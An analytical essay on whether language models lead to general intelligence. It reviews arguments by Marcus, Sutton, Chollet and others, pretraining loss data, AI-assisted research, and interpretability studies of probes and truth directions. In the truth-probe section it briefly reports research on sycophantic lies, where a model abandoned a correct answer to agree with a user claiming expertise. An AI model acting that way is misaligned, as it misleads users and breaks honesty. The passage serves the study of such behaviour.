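ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the ARC-AGI tests, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes while playing unfamiliar puzzle games. In one game it recorded the level, the positions and lengths of the moving parts, and what each control did. Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating", but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He also expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

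Whether it vindicates him depends on where the notes came from. If OpenAI built in a symbolic component, Marcus was right that a network alone wasn't enough. But ordinary training may have taught an LLM to write and use such notes, in which case his opponents were right that a network could learn to manipulate symbols without such a component. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, so he can't yet say which explanation is correct.

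A smaller experiment isolates the symbolic part. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe AlexNot, a puzzle solver they built without a neural network. It searches for programs that reproduce the examples and favours short ones, because a short program that fits the data has probably captured the rule. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes about 30 seconds of processor time and costs a tiny fraction of a cent. AlexNot and the leading neural entry from the 2025 contest did better together than either did alone. Case and Danger don't want to go back to purely symbolic AI, and their result supports Marcus's case for hybrids. However, the puzzles suit a program that looks for short rules, and much of what people deal with has no such rules.

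Marcus's other long-standing complaint is unreliability. He says in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (Marcus, 2026), written in November, that the systems are still poor at following instructions. He cites companies that rehired people after making big claims for AI, and studies that found little return on spending. He allows that things may be improving, though perhaps not fast enough to justify the investment. Poor returns are weak evidence about what models can do, because they also depend on prices and on how well companies use the models. The rehiring is stronger evidence, because those companies tried replacing people with AI and gave up.

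### Imitation and experience

Sutton objects to what LLMs learn from. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, he said that developers train LLMs to behave as people do (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). Without a goal or a reward, a model cannot tell whether its actions were good. He added that good human data are running out and that imitation can't produce new knowledge. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in 2025, illustrates this view by saying that an LLM trained on data from 1900 could not come up with relativity.

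This describes pretraining well, but it leaves out the reward training that now follows. Sutton allows for such training in a speech covered by The Decoder, where he said that generative AI mostly lacks evaluation. A model may generate something new and valuable, but the novelty is lost if nothing recognises its value. A clear goal, such as checkmate, a valid proof or a program that runs, can supply the evaluation. Sutton said that some systems of this kind, including AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, are already "capable of true creativity and true discovery".

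Patel replies that imitation and reinforcement learning are complementary. A network with random parameters would almost never write a valid proof, so it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. But a network that has learned to imitate mathematicians will sometimes succeed, and rewards can then make it succeed more often. Sutton sees no conflict in principle between having prior knowledge and learning more, but he says that in practice people who are fond of prior knowledge tend to neglect learning.

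Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder at their new company, Oak Lab, raises a harder problem with synthetic data, which programs or other models generate and developers increasingly use for training. He asks who would produce it if all the engineers at the big laboratories went on holiday. To train a drone to navigate by echolocation, as bats do, experts would first have to work out which data to generate, whereas a drone that learned from its own flights could do without them.

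The interviewer pointed out that some driverless-car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers had to keep comparing the simulator with real roads and correcting it. He doesn't object to simulators if the agent builds its own and corrects it when its predictions are wrong.

This view rests on Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis, which is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it has to keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny by comparison.

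*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives some support to the bottleneck claim, since it credits the model's gains to better sets of tasks and practice environments, which someone had to set up. But the bottleneck may not last, because models that write good software can also write tasks and simulators. The hypothesis also doesn't show that a model needs to learn about the whole world before it can do most human work, since people also manage with rough approximations.

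### Learning after training

One of Sutton's objections to LLMs as continual learners is that "their weights never change," meaning that their parameters stay fixed after training. He finds it odd that anyone would claim PhD-level expertise for something that has stopped learning. Javed accepts that a model can use new information in its input, but says the model has learned nothing from it, because training has already fixed how it responds to whatever it reads.

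His example of real learning is people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk. Over two or three years they learn to walk again by watching their feet, replacing a sense they had relied on for decades. Notes are good at storing facts, such as that a client dislikes phone calls, but it is much less clear that they could store a skill like this.

Developers can't simply keep training a model as people use it, because of catastrophic forgetting. Many pieces of knowledge share the same parameters, so an update that fits one new example can damage a lot of older knowledge. The coding tool Cursor avoids this by pooling data from many users and updating its autocomplete model in batches. Javed counts that as continual learning, though an inefficient kind. It teaches the model what thousands of programmers have in common, but one of them may want to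 teach it something specific.

Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable", and proposes two changes:

- Each weight gets its own step size, which limits how far one example can move it. The system learns the step sizes as well as the weights, and most of them end up tiny, which protects old knowledge.
- The network keeps receiving new units with random weights. Ordinary training uses random weights only at the start, and this variety gradually runs out. Sutton's group published a version of this method, called continual backprop, in *Nature*.

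Both belong to a larger design, presented in Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), in which every component learns continually and the agent forms its own abstractions for planning. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that Sutton left the programmer John Carmack's company Keen to pursue this work at Oak Lab. Sutton admitted in July that nobody can build the full design yet. He also said in a talk at the National University of Singapore, according to the university, that most existing reinforcement learning algorithms can't learn continually either. So his preferred approach currently lacks much of what he finds missing in LLMs.

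Javed said the new algorithms could "absolutely" work for LLMs, provided that developers trained a new model with them from scratch. If he is right, frozen weights would be a fault in how developers train and release LLMs today, and wouldn't make LLMs a dead end.

How much it matters also depends on the definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count notes as memory, but OpenAI's definition is economic, and notes and a new model every few months might be enough to do most jobs.

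### Skill and the data it takes

Chollet makes a related complaint about how much practice models need. According to The Decoder, he compares skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building roads to new places. In this analogy, scaling up pretraining adds roads without making the system better at building them. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) says that large-scale pretraining "has plateaued on true generalization" and calls for new benchmarks.

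DeepSeek-V4 trained on 33 trillion tokens, while a child probably encounters fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, a ratio of a few hundred thousand to one. This ratio exaggerates the difference in learning efficiency, because the model learns far more facts and languages than any child, and the child gets help from evolution and the senses. Still, only a very large correction would remove the difference.

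The ratio also doesn't quite match Chollet's definition, which measures practice on new tasks. A pretrained model can often pick up a new format or a simple rule from a few examples in its input. Chollet changed his mind about one such ability when OpenAI's o3 did well on the first ARC-AGI test in December 2024, writing that it showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024). GPT-6 Astra has since done well on ARC-AGI-3, which puts systems in environments they haven't seen. These results count against the view that LLM-based systems can only repeat stored skills. They don't show lasting learning, because whatever a model works out during a game is lost afterwards unless a harness saves it.

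### Pure models and systems built around them

The claim that LLMs won't reach AGI can mean that a network trained only to predict text won't reach it, or that nothing built around such a network will. Marcus holds the first, narrower view, since he expects networks to work once they are joined to symbolic parts. Chollet's 2025 statement is also narrow because it concerns pretraining. He treated o3 as something new because it adapted to tasks in a way that earlier GPT models hadn't.

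Sutton is somewhere in between. He accepts that systems that test their own output have made real discoveries, and he told his Chinese interviewers in July that agents were bringing the field back to learning from experience after eight disappointing years. But he wouldn't accept an agent whose weights stay fixed, whatever tools and notes it has. LeCun's position is the broadest because he expects the next breakthrough to come from world models, not LLMs. A system in which a world model plans and an LLM produces the language would still be consistent with his argument.

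GPT-6 Astra's notes are relevant to the broader view as well as to Marcus's. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said that no AI system had learned a model of an environment and then planned with it. AlphaGo could plan because its programmers knew the rules of Go. Javed qualified this, saying that no system does it with abstractions it has discovered itself. Astra worked out how an unfamiliar game behaved, chose its own shorthand and used the result to complete levels, which looks like a small-scale counterexample. The games have a few controls and exact rules, so a household robot would be a much better test of what LeCun has in mind.

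## The case that language models lead to general intelligence, or already show it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argues that predicting text well requires understanding it, whereas sceptics often cite the fact that LLMs learn by predicting text as a reason to doubt that they understand. In a 2023 conversation with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, Sutskever gave the example of a detective novel in which the detective is about to name the criminal on the last page, so the next word is the name. He argued that a system can't reliably predict that word without following the plot.

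The same goes for other text. A chemist's lab report depends on what happened in the flask, and a chess commentator's next sentence depends on the position on the board. On this argument, a system that predicts text well enough must have modelled whatever produced it. Text would then carry much more information about the world than Bender and Koller's octopus story suggests.

### Prediction and compression

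Predicting text well is mathematically equivalent to compressing it well. Suppose two computers have copies of the same language model, and one has to send the other a document in as few bits as possible. Both can compute the model's probabilities for each next token, so the sender can use short codes for likely tokens and long codes for unlikely ones. Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence* that a token with probability p requires at least −log₂ p bits. A token to which the model assigned a 50% probability requires one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 requires ten. For a long document, an algorithm called arithmetic coding gets within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum. Pretraining lowers the average number of bits required per token, so it directly trains the model to compress text.

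A file can be compressed only if it contains regularities. A list of the first million square numbers shrinks to a one-line program, while a million random bits don't shrink at all. A good compressor must therefore have found some of the structure in its data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes pretraining as training a compressor and says that the other methods mostly harness the intelligence it produces. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team linked this idea to Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every program that could have produced the data and favours the short ones. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, so the theory doesn't establish how closely a transformer approximates it.

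In Sutskever's example, predicting the criminal's name correctly would barely improve a model's average score over the novel. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens, and following the plot raises the probability the model gives the right name from 0.1 to 0.9. The penalty on that token falls from 2.3 to 0.1, but the average penalty over the whole novel falls by only about 0.00002. Learning grammar and style reduces the average far more, and a model can sometimes guess the criminal from the conventions of the genre. A network can therefore improve its predictions for a long time without learning to solve mysteries. Eventually it will have learned the easier regularities, and only the harder ones will remain. So there is good reason to expect better prediction to require better models of the world, but the argument doesn't establish how much better prediction has to get.

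### Loss, perplexity and scaling laws

Developers call the average penalty over all the tokens in a test set the loss, as Raschka explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

perplexity = exp(loss)

A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. If the loss falls to 1.8, perplexity falls to about 6.0.

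In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that a language model's loss falls as a power law with increases in computing power, data and parameters. The podcast CoRecursive reproduces their plots. The exponent for computing power was about 0.05, so ten times as much computing power multiplied the loss by about 0.89. A loss of 2.0 would fall to 1.78 after one tenfold increase and to 1.59 after another. Each tenfold increase therefore takes ten times as much computing power as the last one and reduces loss by slightly less.

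These scaling laws predict average loss, but not which abilities come with it. Experiments led by Du (2024) suggest that some abilities appear only once loss falls below a certain level, so nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from weaker models. One reason may be that many tasks require several successive steps. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes ten steps 11% of the time, but at 99% per step it completes them 90% of the time. A steady improvement in prediction can therefore look like a sudden new skill. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026), said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

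### OpenAI's loss data

With his November 2026 post, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99 and GPT-4's was about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

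Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR published an analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). It plotted the losses against the models' release dates, leaving out an unreleased model, and fitted a line with one bend. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR's range for the acceleration is about 4 to 10 times, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese report on the two companies' figures. Under the 2020 scaling law, steady growth in computing power should make loss fall more and more slowly. OpenAI must therefore have increased computing power much faster than before, or found better methods or data.

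The bend in 2026 may be mostly catching up after a slow period in pretraining. As thezvi points out, pretraining loss at OpenAI barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. On this view, there is no reason to expect loss to keep falling at the same rate.

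Anthropic's figures support this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI by publishing the losses of the Claude models. The companies measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. 机器之心 describes Anthropic's curve as clearly steeper in 2026. But by the figures in its article, loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.250 in April 2026, or about 0.02 a year, and then to 0.225 with an unreleased model in November, or about 0.04 a year. The later rate is roughly twice the earlier one, well short of a sevenfold acceleration.

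There are also doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi says the graph may not correct for this. The set of held-out code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Ord also objects that newer models train with more emphasis on code, so they might improve faster on this test than in general. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* tested something similar on 19 models with downloadable weights, and the main result hardly changed whether the test text was code, web pages or a mixture. This makes the objection about code less worrying, though OpenAI's models may differ.

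Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss much of what makes models capable. The next table lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The losses and scores come from 机器之心, and the perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
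| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 176.4 |

o3 scores higher than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, mainly because OpenAI trained it with far more reinforcement learning. If capability depended only on how well a model predicts text, o3 would be about as capable as GPT-4o and less capable than GPT-4.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound.

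Ivanov estimated that roughly half of the best open models' progress on the capability index came from something other than better prediction, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. In a statistical model that predicts the index from loss and release date, the score at a fixed loss rises by 6.9 points a year, while the best open models as a group improve by 13.3 points a year.

METR has looked into why loss at OpenAI bent so sharply when the broader capability indexes did not. Its tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Loss doesn't measure this because it is calculated one prediction at a time, without letting the model reason first.

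The data count against the view that pretraining had stopped improving. They are weaker evidence against Chollet's claim that pretraining had plateaued on true generalisation, since predicting more of OpenAI's own code does not test how quickly a system learns something new.

### Whether current models already qualify

Some academics think that general intelligence has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego (2026) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They look for breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for depth, meaning strong performance within each. They don't require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has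 either, and they don't require a machine to work as a brain does.

Chen and colleagues argue that machines should be judged intelligent by the same standard as people, which is inference to the best explanation. People infer that others are intelligent from their conversation and problem-solving, because intelligence explains that behaviour better than anything else does. Johnson, writing for the university, describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is roughly the ability to pass a Turing test, and in one such test in 2025 the judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals at olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields. Chen and colleagues found that the leading models had reached both levels. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery,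 which they don't require because so few people achieve it, although AI has since settled several famous open problems in mathematics.

They also answer a list of objections, many of which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes along with responses from philosophers. Some of the answers are better than others:

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues | What the answer leaves open |
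| --- | --- | --- |
| Models make things up | People have false memories and biases too | Whether models know as well as experts do when they are likely to be wrong |
| Models have no world model | They need only predict what would happen if things were different | Whether those predictions hold in unfamiliar situations |
| Models have no body | Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech | Whether a system can learn as much without ever having had a body |
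| Models act only when prompted | An oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent | Whether long projects require setting goals of one's own |
| Models need too much data | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took one | Whether intelligence is skill or the speed of acquiring it |

The answer about chess persuades only someone who already thinks of intelligence as skill. On Chollet's definition, if the two players began with the same knowledge and now play equally well, the one who learned faster is more intelligent. In the discussion at Daily Nous, Daniel Story raised a different problem with the answer about bodies. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with what humans can do, but call it an anthropocentric bias to count the human abilities that involve movement.

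### Whether behaviour is enough

In the most direct reply in *Nature*, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people and models are not comparable black boxes. Vannacci's reason is that nobody yet fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, whereas engineers built LLMs and know their operating principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction". Vannacci considers that principle sufficient to explain what the models do. Before attributing intelligence to a system, Vannacci would want evidence that its behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

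This standard is too strict, because no physical system could meet it. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, human behaviour would not go beyond its known mechanism either, but nobody would conclude that people had never been intelligent. Token prediction also explains less than Vannacci suggests. A model predicts tokens whether the proof it writes is correct or wrong, so token prediction alone can't explain why a proof is correct. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, says of LLMs that "we do not understand why we were successful".

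The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a better version of the point at Daily Nous. A large enough look-up table, much like Block's machine of stored replies, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. An inference to the best explanation should therefore use everything known about a system, including how it came about. Maudlin gives the example of a shopper who can normally tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but can't once they know that skilled people have been making imitation fruit.

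Suppose, using invented numbers, that an intelligent person or machine would always answer a certain exam question well. A person without the relevant ability might answer well 1% of the time, while a machine without it might do so 50% of the time because it was trained on thousands of similar answers. A good answer then multiplies the odds of intelligence by 100 for the person but only by 2 for the machine. If the question is unlike anything in the training data, the machine is less likely to answer well without the ability, so a good answer is much stronger evidence of intelligence. Chen and colleagues are therefore right that behaviour can support a conclusion about intelligence, and Maudlin is right that the same behaviour needn't support it equally for people and machines. The case that language models are intelligent depends heavily on how they do on problems that really are new to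 them.

In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that the *Nature* comment assumes functionalism, here the view that anything that consistently behaves as if it were intelligent is intelligent. Salvaggio also calls the evidence circular, because engineers optimise LLMs to produce language that looks thoughtful and then treat that language as evidence of thought. This criticism works well against the Turing test, but less well for tasks where looking right isn't enough. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine whose code runs is functional for coding, but still wouldn't call the machine intelligent, so the remaining disagreement is about what "intelligent" means. For someone who defines general intelligence by what a system can do, functionalism is part of the definition, and it need not extend to consciousness.

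### Models that help to find the next design

LLMs could also lead to AGI indirectly, by speeding up AI research. Even if LeCun or Sutton is right that LLMs are not a design that works, they may help people find one. To do this, a model only has to be good at enough of what AI researchers do, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. It doesn't have to learn continually or understand the physical world. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that METR's evaluations show fast progress in the relevant abilities, and say that these are getting harder to measure.

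In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reports, citing a securities filing, that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level.

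Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code too, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

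These reports are compatible, because doing a large share of the work is not the same as speeding up the whole. If AI makes a share s of a project k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI makes it 45 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.4 times as fast, because the other 70% takes as long as before. Much of that remaining time may be spent waiting for experiments. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need it.

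In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). His assessment sounded more enthusiastic than the October report's. Perhaps the pace changed within weeks, or perhaps AI's help kept progress on a trend that would otherwise have slowed. The interview gave no measurement to compare with the index, so the October report is the better evidence about speed.

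Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, examines the length of research tasks that AI can reliably complete inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark put that length at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Real research is messier than benchmarks, and someone who forecast research automation from the benchmark alone would expect it too early.

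Faster progress may also have a simpler cause, a one-off gain from training models to reason. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three of four capability measures, seemingly because of reasoning models. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced such models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Hardly anyone credited AI assistance for the first speedup, because the agents of 2024 were too weak to help much. The second may be the same gain from reasoning training, which Anthropic got later.

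How much AI research could speed up also depends on whether better ideas can make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, though the estimates are very uncertain. If researchers, human or artificial, could find such improvements with small experiments, progress could accelerate a great deal without more chips. But many improvements show their full value only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a hypothetical method that saves 10% of the computing power in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient, so a small test would make it look hardly worth having. Davidson accepts that this counts against an acceleration driven by software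 alone, but guesses that the effect is small, given how companies probably measure their progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle it.

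## Whether models only compare word vectors

If Sutskever is right, a network that predicts text well enough contains models of whatever the text is about. A popular counterargument is that LLMs turn words into lists of numbers and compare the lists, so they can capture only which words go together. Experiments can help decide between these views because researchers can read and change any number inside a network.

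### Words and the company they keep

The linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". This idea, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis, is that words with similar meanings turn up in similar contexts. Someone who reads "a second glass of pulque" and "pulque gives me a headache" can guess that pulque is an alcoholic drink without having seen any.

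In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, a program that learns word vectors on this principle. In one version, a very small network predicts the words around each word in a text, and training adjusts the word's vector to improve the predictions. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes a widely used set of vectors with 300 numbers for each of three million words and phrases, learned from about 100 billion tokens of news. Each word has only one vector, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

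The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the dot product, the sum of the products of matching entries, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. Two vectors that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0.

Directions can also stand for relations, as the best-known example shows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first entry tracks royalty and the second tracks gender. Let "king" be (0.9, 0.8), "man" (0.1, 0.8), "woman" (0.1, −0.8) and "queen" (0.7, −0.9). Then

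king − man + woman = (0.9, −0.8)

The result has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with "queen", 0.75 with "woman" and 0.12 with "king". With real word vectors, the word nearest the result is often "king" itself, so the standard test excludes the three input words from the possible answers.

### The argument from word vectors

In a 2025 essay on the discussion site The Motte, *Is your "AI Assistant" smarter than an Orangutan?*, a pseudonymous machine-learning engineer applies this picture to ChatGPT, Claude and their rivals. The engineer gives the example of subtracting the vector for "legs" from the vector for "reptile" to get one close to "snake". The engineer argues that such directions can't capture what is real, and concludes that the orangutan is smarter than the chatbots.

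The argument has some force. Word vectors come only from text, so they record how people use words. "2" and "1024" both appear before plural nouns, which makes their vectors more similar. A false sentence can use the same words in the same ways as a true one. Counting which words appear near each other is enough to put "king − man + woman" close to "queen", so a clever answer is weak evidence that a system contains anything more than these word statistics.

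The engineer makes four claims that researchers can test:

- "Mary has 2 children" and "Mary has 1024 children" "may as well be identical statements" to an LLM.
- An LLM has no way to encode whether a statement is true, or at least it is close to mathematically impossible.
- LLMs have trouble counting because one positive integer points in much the same direction as another.
- A chatbot playing chess forgets the position after a few turns.

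Even in word2vec, "hot" and "cold" tend to have similar vectors because they occur in much the same contexts, so the engineer is wrong to think that a dot product can identify antonyms.

### What happens to the vectors

The larger mistake is that the argument describes a different kind of system. In a language model, the same network holds the word vectors and predicts the next token, with dozens of layers changing the vectors in between. The engineer instead puts prediction in a separate "interface layer" outside the model. Averaging the fixed word vectors gives the same result for "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", but a transformer processes the two sentences differently because it has information about word order.

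Attention does use dot products. But it compares queries with keys, and a match between them needn't mean that two words have similar meanings. Feed-forward layers do something else again. In a simple design, such a layer multiplies, adds and replaces negative results with zero, which is enough to find the gap between two quantities:

|x − y| = max(0, x − y) + max(0, y − x)

With 2 children and 1,024 pizzas, the result is 1,022.

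This establishes what a network could compute. Whether training produces anything of the kind is a question about particular models.

### Probes and interventions

Researchers often start with a probe, a small classifier that they train on a network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing an input. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. If the probe can identify a property of inputs it wasn't trained on, such as whether a statement is true, the activations contain information about that property.

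The network might not use the information a probe finds, though. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore call probing "correlational, not causal". A stronger test is to alter the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. For example, if researchers change what looks like a record of the US state from Texas to California, and the model then names California's capital, the record helped produce the answer.

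### Boards inside a network

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The game suits such tests because whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check for memorisation, they picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained the model again without the games that began with it, a quarter of the total. The error rate rose only to 0.02%.

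A nonlinear probe could read the state of each square from the activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes had done badly because they were trained to classify discs as black or white, while the network represented them as "mine" or "yours", which swap with every turn. With the new labels, a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time.

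They then switched one disc from "yours" to "mine" by adding a single vector at each layer of the network, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without this intervention to 0.10 with it. So the network had a record of the board and used it to predict moves.

Othello-GPT doesn't use only its internal record of the board to predict legal moves. From about halfway through a game, it sometimes computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty. But altering the internal record still changed the model's predictions late in the game.

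According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, LeCun has argued that LLMs which generate one token at a time lack world models in principle. Othello-GPT generates one token at a time and tracks how each move changes the board, so generating text this way does not rule out at least a simple world model. It is weaker evidence about chatbots playing chess, because it was trained only on Othello. The engineer may well have been right that the chatbots of 2025 lost track of the position. But the essay's explanation, their limited context window, is probably not the cause, because the moves of an entire chess game take only a few hundred tokens, a tiny fraction of what current models can process.

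### Directions for truth

The engineer points out that "Donald Trump is the 47th President of the United States" would have the same direction if Trump had lost the 2024 election. The sentence would look the same, but the training text would have been different, and so would the model's parameters. A network can therefore process a sentence differently depending on whether it fits what other texts reported. This difference tracks truth only to the extent that those texts are accurate.

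Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2024 study in which a classifier applied to the middle layers of Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, separated clearly true statements from clearly false ones with 94% accuracy. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) complicates this result. The researchers trained a linear probe at each of the 32 layers of a newer version of the model. They scored each probe by the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

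On simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", the probe was nearly perfect from layer 4. On statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the same probe scored close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. It seems to have detected something like whether the city and country go together, regardless of the "not", which is what the word-vector argument predicts. But in the middle layers, probes trained on the plain statements also worked on the negated ones, so the argument describes this model's early layers fairly well but fails in the middle ones.

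Probes did less well on statements that took several steps to check, such as a claim about how many of five cities were in Germany. For these statements, the signal appeared in later layers and was less consistent. Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. A probe trained on one kind worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model dropped its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying did well on each, so the model did encode something general.

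In the interventions, however, pushing activations along a direction specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction slightly worsened its performance. The general direction may help an observer detect truth without being part of what produces the model's answer. So LLMs can encode truth, but we shouldn't expect a single measurement to catch every falsehood.

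### Numbers on a clock

How different are 2 and 4 to an LLM? Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at how three mid-sized models represent whole numbers and add those below 100. They found that a number a has a position on a line and also on four circles, with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Each circle contributes two coordinates:

cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T)

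Together, the line and circles form a kind of helix. On the circle with period 10, numbers with the same last digit share a position, and the circle with period 2 separates odd numbers from even ones.

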